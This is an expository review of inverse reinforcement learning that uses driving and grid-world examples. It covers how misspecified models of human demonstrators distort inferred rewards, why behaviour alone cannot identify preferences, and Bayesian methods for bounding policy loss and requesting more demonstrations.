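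Short sight has a similar effect. In a driving simulation, the goal was to merge a car into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up its speed. The four candidate rewards differed only in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead did the same when speed mattered little, but left the road to pass the car in front when it mattered a lot. The log loss was 1.383 for the seven-step driver, barely better than the 1.386 from treating all four candidates as equally likely. It fell to 0.824 for the five-step driver and 0.690 for the three-step driver.

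A learner that models the driver as short-sighted can treat the swerve as evidence that the driver values speed, then plan further ahead and merge safely. If it models the driver as far-sighted instead, it has to treat the swerve as a fully considered choice, so it will infer that the driver values speed more than staying on the road.

Chan and colleagues also tested a faster method that returns one best estimate of the reward. For the seven-step driver, the estimated weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet a car that optimised the estimate scored 0.856, where 1 is the best possible drive and 0 is driving straight on at constant speed. The reward would have seemed nearly right in a test drive in that scene. The results also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because its search started from the true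 weights, which a real learner would not have.

### Worse than no inference

In the second part of the study, the learner treated every person as noisily rational with β = 10, whatever their actual bias. The resulting errors were much larger than the differences in error between correctly modelled biases. For some biases, the learner did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

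Inference can do this because it makes the learner confident. A learner that considers 64 candidate rewards equally likely gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 64, but a learner that has settled on the wrong reward may give the true one only 1 in 1,000, for a log loss of 6.9.

In one of Chan and colleagues' grid worlds, a small reward lies near the person and a larger one lies further away. If the person plans at most four steps ahead, they don't take the larger reward into account and walk to the smaller one. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational treats this as a choice between the two rewards, so it infers that the distant one can't be much better than the near one.

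The learner does not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, it did better knowing the type of bias but not its strength than assuming the person was noisily rational. It also did better when it assumed a short planning horizon for a person who actually had a low discount factor, or the reverse. But it had to know the bias quite exactly to do better than it would have by learning from a rational person.

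Chan and colleagues suggest that demonstrators could reveal more by deliberately acting short-sightedly. That might be reasonable in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean asking someone to swerve. The evidence also comes entirely from simulated people with one bias each, while a real driver may be impatient, overconfident and distracted at once.

### Options the person never had

A demonstrator model also assumes a list of things the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

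The denominator in the noisily rational formula is a sum over the options, so an error in the list of options changes what each choice implies. At worst, the learner infers the opposite of the person's true preference. Suppose a person knows of two routes, one with nine hazards and one with eight, and takes the one with eight. If the learner's list instead has routes with eight, three and one hazards, the person appears to have chosen the most dangerous route, and the learner infers that they like hazards.

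Freedman and colleagues used simulated grid worlds containing lava and a goal to measure how much return a robot lost by being wrong about which routes a person could take. The worst results came when the robot's list of the person's options included the best route, which was unavailable to the person, but left out some routes the person did have. The average loss in that case was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the list included every route the person had, as well as the best one, the average loss was 0.23. The median loss was zero in both cases because most errors did not change the robot's behaviour, so a test that reported only typical results would have shown no loss.

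They advise erring towards a long list, because including the options that the person considered and rejected makes the chosen option less likely to look like the worst one. But a long list can also cause harm. In another of their grids, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that stopped short and avoided the lava. The person's best route crossed some lava, so the robot learned a badly wrong reward and lost 0.67. A choice missing from the robot's list is easier to deal with, because the robot can detect that its model is wrong and switch to a safe default.

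### How much a small error matters

No model of human behaviour will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this. It measures a model's error by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour, which is the average of log(true probability / model's probability) over the actions the person takes. The divergence is zero when the two agree.

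The discouraging theorem covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any recording and any assumed model of the demonstrator, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the largest possible.

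Such a person would have a sharp extra preference for the exact angles in the recording, say 3.27 and 1.84 degrees, but only if they had one particular reward. The affected intervals are so narrow that they contain almost no probability, so the divergence from the model stays tiny. But the recording consists only of those angles, so the extra preference determines which reward truly fits best. A learner that doesn't account for it can end up at the far end of the range. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since real biases don't concentrate on the exact actions that happen to be in the data.

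Their encouraging theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Under it, the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most

(2 / c) × the average divergence between the person and the model

so improving the model lowers the limit on the error in proportion. The condition concerns the logarithm of an action's probability, seen as a function of the reward weights. Its graph must curve downwards everywhere by at least c, both for the person and for the model. This implies that once an action has started to become less likely as a weight increases, it cannot become more likely again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla.

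Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this in a 3 by 3 grid. Going up was the best move when a reward weight was between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Planning over several steps can easily produce this pattern, because one action may lead towards two different goals.

Even where the condition holds, c can be too small for the limit to be useful. On the winding road, the curvature for a noisily rational driver is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of overtaking. Suppose the collision cost could be anything up to 100. At a cost of 100, a driver with β = 0.5 still overtakes 6 per cent of the time. If the divergence between this driver and the model is 0.01, the root-mean-square error in the inferred cost is at most about 13. A driver with β = 5 would overtake about twice in a trillion decisions, and the same calculation gives a limit of more than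 200,000. The choices of a driver who almost never overtakes give the learner very little information about the cost, so a slight error in the model can change the estimate greatly.

For short-sighted demonstrators, Hong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the divergence itself, proportional to the error in the discount factor. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and a true discount factor of 0.89 mistaken for 0.9, the bound is 3.6. A person could always take an action that the model gives a 2.6 per cent chance and still be within that bound. The actual divergence would normally be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

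Their experiments are more reassuring than these limits. In grid worlds, they gave simulated people false beliefs about slipping or too low a discount factor, and small divergences came with small reward errors. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the pad's inferred position fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a clone of the human play. But in each experiment the learner had to infer only one number, the size of a reward or the position of the pad, and a reward with many weights can be wrong in many more ways.

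### Which errors a model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors each common demonstrator model can contain and still yield a correct reward. They assumed unlimited data and counted a learned reward as correct if it had the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

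A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error by either standard. By the looser standard, a learner that assumes noisy rationality gets the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the exact frequencies. This guarantee doesn't cover the short-sighted driver at the petrol station, who seldom takes the best action there. By the stricter standard, a learner that assumes noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β.

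The theorem is consistent with the introduction's example, where a wrong β led the learner to a collision weight of −41 instead of −50 and changed how the car behaved. Both weights keep the car behind the lorry on the road where the demonstrator drove, as the theorem guarantees. They lead to different behaviour only on another road, where the collision risk is 9 in 100. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right behaviour once the transition probabilities change, so engineers still have reason to choose β carefully, as in the next section's Bayesian method.

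None of the common models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to give a similar reward, however small the error. They had presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct one would.

In their example, a traveller can go from home to work directly or stop at a café on the way. Starting from any reward, they add 900 for going from home to the café and subtract 1,000 for going from the café to work. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 and the two changes cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.9 cannot tell the new reward from the old one. With a discount factor of 0.89, the loss counts as only 890, so the changes make the café route more attractive by 10. Scaling up both changes increases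 this difference, which can then outweigh everything else in the reward.

Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose that on a slippery grid, an attempt to move right leads right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward gives +1 for all three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1 per attempt, so they look identical on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the traveller always moves straight, an attempt to move right earns +1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

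Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. The ordinary distance between two sets of reward weights is a poor measure of how much the resulting behaviour differs. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way but changes no decision. A very small reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

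The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate define tolerance by the worst case, so a model fails if there is even one badly behaved pair of rewards. Their theorems do not show that large errors are typical. The café example depends on rewards of 900 and −1,000 that almost cancel, and an engineer could rule these out by allowing only a few features with moderate weights. Hong and colleagues did something like this when they left only one number unknown. Skalse and Abate agree that such a restriction can help, but the true reward has to be among those allowed. An engineer who leaves out a feature for cyclists gains stability but will never learn that cyclists matter.

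### Four readings of an amber light

All these results assume some model of the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to determine both the demonstrator model and the reward.

We can model a person as a reward and a planner, where the planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A planner and reward fit the person if the planner, given that reward, produces the person's behaviour.

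Take a driver who always speeds up at an amber light. At least four pairs fit:

| Reading | Reward for speeding up | Reward for braking | Planner | What a machine with this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of speed | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Speeds up |
| Anti-rational hater of speed | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Brakes |
| Indifferent driver | 0 | 0 | Speeds up whatever the reward | Either |
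| Careful driver who misjudges distance | Negative if the light will turn red first | 0 | Takes the best action, but believes the car will always get through | Brakes if it can't get through |

The proof works for any behaviour. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, a planner that maximises immediate reward will reproduce the behaviour exactly. A planner that minimises immediate reward will do the same if the sign of the reward is reversed. A planner that produces the behaviour regardless of its reward is compatible with any reward.

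Watching the driver on more roads does not help, because each construction covers every situation. This makes the problem worse than the one in the introduction. There, the learner knew how the driver planned, so watching the driver on a road with a hard shoulder could distinguish a fear of collisions from a dislike of crossing the centre line.

A machine that has no information about the planner cannot protect itself by hedging either. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the true reward is −1 for speeding up and 1 for braking, a machine that speeds up loses 2 compared with the best action. If the rewards are reversed, a machine that brakes loses the same amount. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, which is half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

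### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A prior based on this measure halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of length, so a pair that needs 20 more bits starts out about a million times less probable.

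Suppose the shortest program for the driver's behaviour has length K. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour generates that behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than K. The explanations in which the driver loves speed, hates it or is indifferent to it each add only a few lines to the behaviour program, so all three are close to the minimum length. A simplicity prior therefore puts them among the most probable explanations.

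The sensible reading probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how badly the driver misjudges distance, when, and how much worse the error gets at night or in the rain. A full account of a person's biases would contain many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. They give arguments for the conjecture that the sensible reading is longer, but do not prove it.

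Even if the conjecture is false, we cannot use the prior to distinguish the sensible reading from its exact opposite. Negating the reward and making the planner pursue the negative of whatever reward it receives turns one into the other. The change takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long.

Other definitions of simplicity have the same problem. Requiring a simple reward favours the indifferent driver, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring a simple planner favours the driver who loves speed. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve it. The argument does depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would need to know that explanation already to design the language.

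### What a normative assumption adds

People nevertheless judge each other's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are plausible for a human and what counts as roughly rational.

A couple of such assumptions are enough to interpret the driver's behaviour at the amber light. If drivers do what they want more often than what they don't, the anti-rational and indifferent readings can be ruled out. If hardly anyone wants to drive into crossing traffic, a careful driver who misjudges distance becomes a more plausible explanation than one who wants speed whatever the risk. Neither assumption could have come from recordings of the driver's behaviour. Noisy rationality is also a normative assumption, and a strong one, because it attributes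 every consistent habit to the reward.

Some of the missing information may lie in how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand and calls his bet, either to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. She wants the money if she calls because her cards make her likely to win, but she wants Bob to win if she calls because his confident manner convinces her that she will lose. A record of her reasoning could distinguish the two motives, but only for someone who already knows which part of it represents her estimated chance of winning.

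The theorem rules out methods that start from complete ignorance, and a critic can reply that nobody needs them because engineers never start there. Engineers can assume that people are roughly rational and learn the exceptions, and Chan and colleagues' finding that the right type of bias is often enough supports this approach. The theorem still matters for such methods, because each must get its normative assumption from somewhere, and an error in that assumption will not show up as a poor fit to the data.

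### Learning the demonstrator model

One option is to write known biases into the model by hand. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review methods for people who discount hyperbolically and people who are sensitive to risk. These methods help only with biases that someone has thought to include.

Another approach is to learn the planner from data, which Skalse and Abate credit Shah and colleagues with pioneering in 2019. One form uses tasks where the researchers already know the reward. For example, they might pay drivers for each safe crossing of a simulated junction. If a driver still speeds up at amber and often hits crossing traffic, the likely cause is poor judgement. The learner can fit a planner to such mistakes and then apply it to ordinary driving, where the reward is unknown. The normative assumption here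 is that the driver really wanted the payment and plans the same way outside the simulator. In the other form, the planner starts out as noisily rational and the learner adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. Shah and colleagues found only limited benefits over assuming noisy rationality. They attributed this to their use of a neural network as the planner, which was less reliable than exact planning.

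Changes in a person's behavior over time could also help show what they want. Suppose a new driver speeds up at 40 of every 100 amber lights in the first month and at 10 of every 100 a year later. If practice brings people closer to what they want, speeding up was a mistake, and the anti-rational reading no longer fits. In their Lunar Lander experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were still learning by stopping a simulated player's training early. Treating these players as fully trained caused errors in the learned reward, which shrank as the players approached full training. But practice can also make people careless. If a driver leaves shorter gaps each year because nothing has gone wrong yet, assuming that practice brings people closer to what they want would wrongly suggest that the driver likes tailgating.

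A more cautious approach is to avoid choosing a single reward. Kim and colleagues' method, from the previous section, keeps every reward under which the demonstrator's shortfall stays within a declared limit. For the driver who misjudges bends, a learner that assumes perfect choice puts the collision penalty at 40 or less, and a car that planned with such a penalty could overtake on the winding road too. If the learner allows a shortfall of 0.9, it keeps every collision penalty up to 50, including the true one. A car that plans with the highest penalty in this set stays behind the lorry.

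The allowance has to be set using information from outside the recording. An allowance of 0.9 is just large enough for the set to include the true reward. With an allowance of 0.5, the highest collision penalty in the set would be about 46. A car planning with that penalty would still stay behind the lorry on the winding road, but it would overtake where the risk of a collision was 8.7 in 100, which it should not do under the true reward. A large allowance avoids this, but the car then stays behind lorries it could safely pass. It also doesn't exclude the indifferent driver, whose reward is zero everywhere, because no behaviour falls short under that reward.

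## One safe-driving demonstration: bounding the loss when the reward is unknown

Kim and colleagues' method treats all the rewards within its allowance alike, whereas Bayesian IRL gives each one a probability. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used those probabilities to put an upper limit on how much a policy could be losing when the reward is unknown. They had in mind cases such as a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift patients out of bed. If the limit is too high, the robot should ask for more demonstrations before lifting anyone.

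### From sampled rewards to a bound

The method needs a policy to test, some demonstrations, and a model or simulator of the environment. The policy can come from IRL, behaviour cloning or an engineer's own rules. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw many rewards from the posterior, so that rewards which explain the demonstrations well turn up more often.
2. Compute the policy loss of the policy under test for each sampled reward.
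3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off the loss at a position slightly above the chosen quantile.

On the winding road behind the lorry, suppose the learner is unsure whether the driver's collision penalty is 20, 50 or 100. Step 2 gives these losses:

| Collision penalty | Loss from following | Loss from overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 5.4 |

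The bound depends on how often each penalty appears among the samples. If 97 per cent of them have a penalty of 50 and 3 per cent have a penalty of 100, the VaR of overtaking at the 95 per cent level is 0.9. The possible loss of 5.4 lies in the tail, which VaR does not measure. Brown and Niekum note that CVaR could replace VaR.

The quantile, α, is usually 0.9 or higher. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the 950th smallest loss is an estimate of the VaR, but another thousand samples would give a slightly different estimate, and either could be too low. Brown and Niekum therefore move further up the list, to position

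k = Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

where N is the number of samples and z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Here that gives

950 + 1.645 × √47.5 − 0.5 = 960.8

so the bound is the 961st smallest loss. The reasoning is the same as for counting heads in coin tosses. Each sampled loss has a 95 per cent chance of lying below the true VaR, so about 950 of them do, with a standard deviation of 6.9. The count exceeds 961 only about one time in twenty. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaces this approximation with the exact binomial distribution, which leads to the same position for these numbers. With fewer than 59 samples, no position is high enough to give 95 per cent confidence.

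The two 95 per cent figures cover different uncertainties. The quantile α covers uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward, which more demonstrations can reduce, while the confidence level covers sampling error, which more computation can reduce. Neither covers the chance that a particular drive goes badly, because each loss is an average over drives. Tripathi's cut-off was also a quantile, but of returns across rollouts under one known reward.

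Losses also need a common scale, since rescaling a reward changes the losses but not the decisions. Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. On that scale, a rare disaster adds little to the loss. The overtaking car has a discounted collision total of 0.09, so if the driver likes speed at all, overtaking can't lose more than 0.09, however harsh the collision penalty. A car that dawdles behind the lorry when the penalty is 20 loses 0.086. An engineer who sets an acceptable loss without considering this scale could treat a one-in-ten chance of a crash as minor.

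### Two hundred grids

Earlier bounds relied on the fact that policies with similar feature totals have similar returns. Brown and Niekum derived a simple version, equal to the largest difference in any one total. It holds for every possible reward if the demonstrator is optimal and their totals are accurate.

The feature-count bound covers every possible reward, including absurd ones. In the lorry example, following and overtaking differ most in speed, 5 against 8.6, so the bound on the loss from overtaking is 3.6. The loss could be that large only under a reward that penalises speed and does not penalise collisions.

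In practice the learner also has to estimate the totals from recordings. In 2008 Syed and Schapire calculated how many demonstrations would be enough, but their bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum compared that bound with their own on 200 random grids of 9 by 9 cells, with eight kinds of terrain. Each move went in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time and sideways otherwise. A computer demonstrated the best policy for a randomly drawn reward, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produced the policy under test.

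| Demonstrations | VaR bound, α = 0.95 | VaR bound, α = 0.99 | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.94 that the VaR method reached with one. (The formula printed in the paper gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59, but the comparison is much the same.) No policy on these grids can lose more than 10, because rewards in any two cells differ by at most 1 and the discount weights on the steps add up to 10. The older bound stays above 10 for at least the first hundred demonstrations, so until then it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

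A low bound is useful only if it is correct. The bound at α = 0.95 was at least as high as the true loss in 98 per cent of the grids. To test the bounds on worse policies, Brown and Niekum took the best policy for each grid and replaced its action with a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After nine demonstrations, the bounds were still correct more than 95 per cent of the time. After only one, they were correct less often as the policies got worse, except at α = 0.99.

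These tests suited the method because the demonstrator was optimal and the true rewards came from the same uniform distribution the learner used as its prior. A posterior should be well calibrated under those conditions.

### Ranking three drivers

The driving test had no true reward to compare against. Brown and Niekum built a simulator in which a car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and must change lanes to avoid other cars. It can also leave the road on either side. The reward had six features, one for each of the three lanes and two roadsides, and one for collisions. The single demonstration lasted 100 steps and came from a trained program that changed lanes at random while avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

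They then computed bounds for three policies. A safe one kept to the right-hand lane, a careless one changed lanes at random, ignoring other cars, and a hostile one tried to hit other cars. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | VaR bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Careless | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Hostile | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

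The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, while the feature-count bound ranks the safe one last. The safe car stays in one lane and the demonstrator used all three, so their lane totals differ greatly. Collisions are much rarer than time steps spent in a lane, so they affect the totals less, and even the hostile car's totals end up closer to the demonstrator's. The VaR method avoids this mistake because it also uses the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator moves out of the way whenever a collision is likely, rewards that ignore collisions become improbable.

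However, a careless car with more than 13 collisions scores only 0.24 higher than the safe car, whose 0.85 reflects remaining doubt about which lane the demonstrator prefers. An engineer who had set the limit at 1.1 would have accepted both. With one demonstration, the bound was more useful for choosing between these policies than for deciding whether any of them was safe enough to deploy.

### Trusting a noisy demonstrator

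The bound also depends on the assumed value of β, which Brown and Niekum call c. To test this, they made the grid demonstrator take a random action 20 per cent of the time. When the learner assumed a β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. With β = 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss.

If the learner assumes too high a β, it mistakes slips for near-indifference, as in the introduction. Suppose the driver's true collision penalty is 50, and the driver follows the lorry except for random slips, which lead to overtaking one time in ten. At β = 50, the learner infers a collision penalty of about 40.5 and estimates that overtaking loses 0.04, when the true loss is 0.9. At β = 1, it would infer a penalty of about 64 and a loss of 2.2 from the same recordings. These estimates are also wrong, but they err on the side of caution.

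Brown and Niekum removed duplicate state-action pairs from the demonstrations because very frequent pairs can distort the posterior. This could give slips even more weight, since a driver who overtook once in a hundred encounters with the lorry would then look the same as one who overtook fifty times.

### A demonstrator who wants the risk

Even with the right β, the bound has the same limit as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, because it measures performance by the demonstrator's own reward. After enough recordings of the late driver in the introduction, most sampled rewards will have collision penalties near 20. Overtaking loses nothing under those rewards, so a car that overtakes will have a bound close to zero and pass the check. A car that stays safely behind the lorry loses 1.8 and may fail. If the demonstrator drove in Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" style, a policy that hit as many cars as possible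 could also pass. The hostile policy in the driving test did badly only because the demonstration was safe.

An engineer can fix part of this through the prior. If the prior assigns zero probability to collision penalties below 50, recordings of the late driver will push the posterior towards 50 but not below it. Overtaking then shows a loss of 0.9. This works only for the parts of the task reward that the engineer already knows, and the remaining weights are still learned from the driver.

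### Reweighting recorded outcomes

If someone has scored the recorded drives by the task reward, the demonstrator's motives matter much less. Off-policy evaluation uses such scores to estimate the return of a new policy from drives recorded under an old one. It gives more weight to the drives that the new policy would be more likely to produce:

estimated return = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ Gᵢ

Here n is the number of drives and Gᵢ is the return of drive i. The weight ρᵢ is the product of π(a | s) / b(a | s) over all steps in the drive, where π is the new policy and b is the recorded driver's policy. The probabilities of how the road situation changes after each action cancel out because they are the same under both policies.

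Suppose a recorded driver overtakes on the winding road with probability 0.2, and the new policy would do so with probability 0.5. Each drive contains one decision, either to follow throughout or to overtake at once. The engineer has three recordings:

| Recorded drive | Return | Weight | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows throughout | 5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 3.125 |
| Follows throughout | 5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 3.125 |
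| Overtakes safely | 9.5 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 23.75 |

The last column adds up to 30, so the estimated return is 10, but the new policy's true expected return is 4.55. The estimate is too high because the one recorded overtaking succeeded. If it had ended in a collision, with a return of −44.5, the estimate would have been −35. The method is correct on average over many sets of recordings, but a rare crash can greatly change the estimate from any one set. Longer drives make this worse because the ratios multiply. Ten decisions with a ratio of 2.5 give a single drive a weight of about 9,500. If the driver never overtakes, the recordings contain no overtaking to reweight.

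Brown explains that off-policy evaluation normally requires samples of the true reward and the action probabilities of the policy that produced the data, and that IRL demonstrations include neither. Brown and Niekum's bound doesn't need them and can cover actions that nobody demonstrated. However, it requires a model of the demonstrator and a model or simulator of the environment, and it still judges a policy by the demonstrator's own reward.

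### Finding out how bad a collision is

Demonstrations can show that a driver avoids an outcome without showing how bad the driver thinks it is. On the winding road, a driver with β = 0.5 follows the lorry 99.9 per cent of the time if the collision penalty is 200, and even more reliably if it is 1,000. After a thousand recorded decisions to follow, a penalty of 1,000 would be only about twice as probable as one of 200. But the difference matters on a straight road where overtaking fails once in a hundred attempts, because the car should overtake there if the penalty is 200 but not if it is 1,000.

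Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, propose using another part of the person's behaviour, their caution. People slow down and take more care when a mistake could be catastrophic. The extra time or effort they are willing to spend indicates how much they fear the outcome.

They tested this on a 4-by-6 grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. For each move, the player chooses a direction and a level of care c. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and otherwise in a random direction. The penalty for a move rises in proportion to c.

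The player's level of care indicates how large the penalty for a fall is. Suppose that each level of care reduces the reward by 1 and that a quarter of the slips near the edge end in a fall. If the penalty for a fall is 100, the best level is 4, and if it is 1,000, the best level is 7. Each extra level halves the risk, so the player should add about one level each time the penalty doubles. Someone who only watched the player's route might see no difference between the two cases. Once the player has reached the highest level, a larger penalty can't make them any more careful, so their level of care no longer indicates how much larger it is.

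As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison used an entropy-based IRL method without the care signal. Given 10,000 computer-generated rollouts, it located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. With the care signal, 100 rollouts from an optimal computer player were enough to recover how severe the penalty was. One of the researchers then played ten games by hand, holding a key down for longer to take more care. The rewards inferred from those games varied considerably from cell to cell but still showed that falling was catastrophic.

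The two conditions were not fully comparable, because moves in the baseline environment never slipped. The player also indicated the level of care explicitly by how long they pressed the key. On a road, the learner would have to infer care from speed or hesitation, a problem Hanslope and Aitchison leave for later work. It would also have to assume that the driver's care matched the danger, so a habitual tailgater who never slows down would appear to think collisions are mild.

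### Planning for the harsher rewards

When the severity of an outcome is unknown, a policy can allow for the possibility that it is high. Suppose the posterior gives an 80 per cent chance to a collision penalty of 20 and a 20 per cent chance to one of 100. The average penalty is 36, so overtaking is worth 5.36 on average and following is worth 5. A car that optimises for the average will therefore overtake, even though there is a 20 per cent chance that the penalty is 100 and overtaking is worth only −0.4. Following avoids that risk but is worth 0.36 less on average.

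Brown and Niekum illustrated this with a grid of white and red cells. The single demonstration started from one cell and went around the red cells, and the robot had to plan from another. The most likely reward made red only slightly worse than white, so the policy based on it took more risk. Brown and Niekum then changed that policy one cell at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the VaR at α = 0.99, until no single change reduced it further. The final policy avoided red. In later work, Brown replaced this search with an algorithm that directly balances expected return against CVaR over the posterior.

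*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another grid example. A demonstration leaves one cell's reward unknown, and a shortcut to the goal runs through that cell. Planning with the average reward gives the shortcut a value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. Planning with the average minus two standard deviations reduces the shortcut's value to 2.7, so the robot takes the detour.

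*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated ground robot in a village with grass, asphalt and mud. The method measures how uncertain the learner is about each terrain's weight. If the uncertainty is above a chosen level, the terrain gets the lowest weight available; otherwise it gets its average weight. The robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios, and in all three it spent less of its journey there than it did with related methods. The study also tracked path length, because a robot can reduce its risk by taking very long detours.

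Avoiding whatever the demonstrator never visited would help the car in the introduction, whose line reward sent it along the hard shoulder, but only if the shoulder is one of the features. Otherwise the learner can't distinguish the shoulder from other tarmac and has no reason to be uncertain about it. The unfamiliar option is also sometimes the safer one. For example, a car whose brakes have failed should use the shoulder even if no demonstrator ever did.

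### Asking for the missing demonstration

A robot can handle uncertainty about the reward by acting cautiously, which gives up some return. It can instead try to reduce the uncertainty by asking for help where its policy might be going wrong. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot computes the VaR of its policy loss from each possible starting state and asks for a demonstration in the state where the VaR is highest. It repeats this until the highest VaR falls below a chosen threshold.

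A simpler rule, asking wherever the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict, can waste questions. In one grid, the robot couldn't avoid a blue cell from any of the rightmost squares. Under the simpler rule it kept asking about those squares, while under the VaR rule it moved on to a yellow cell that it could still avoid. In a similar grid, asking at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the VaR rule to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. In a highway simulator where the researchers drove by keyboard, the questions moved towards rarer situations as the number of demonstrations grew.

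They also taught a robot arm to set a table. It had to place a vase in the centre without putting it on top of other objects, and put a spoon in a bowl. The learning trials used synthetic demonstrations, and the researchers then tried the learned rewards on a real robot. On average over 100 trials, questions based on VaR led to smaller placement errors than questions chosen at random, and the bound stayed above the actual worst error.

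Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) identify a weakness in this rule in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A large loss from one starting state may come from a mistake much later in the journey. If a car takes the wrong line at a roundabout ten minutes from home, the rule may select the driveway for a demonstration, where the driver's next action reveals nothing useful. They instead estimate how much a demonstration would reveal about mistakes in each state, and can request whole drives as well as single actions.

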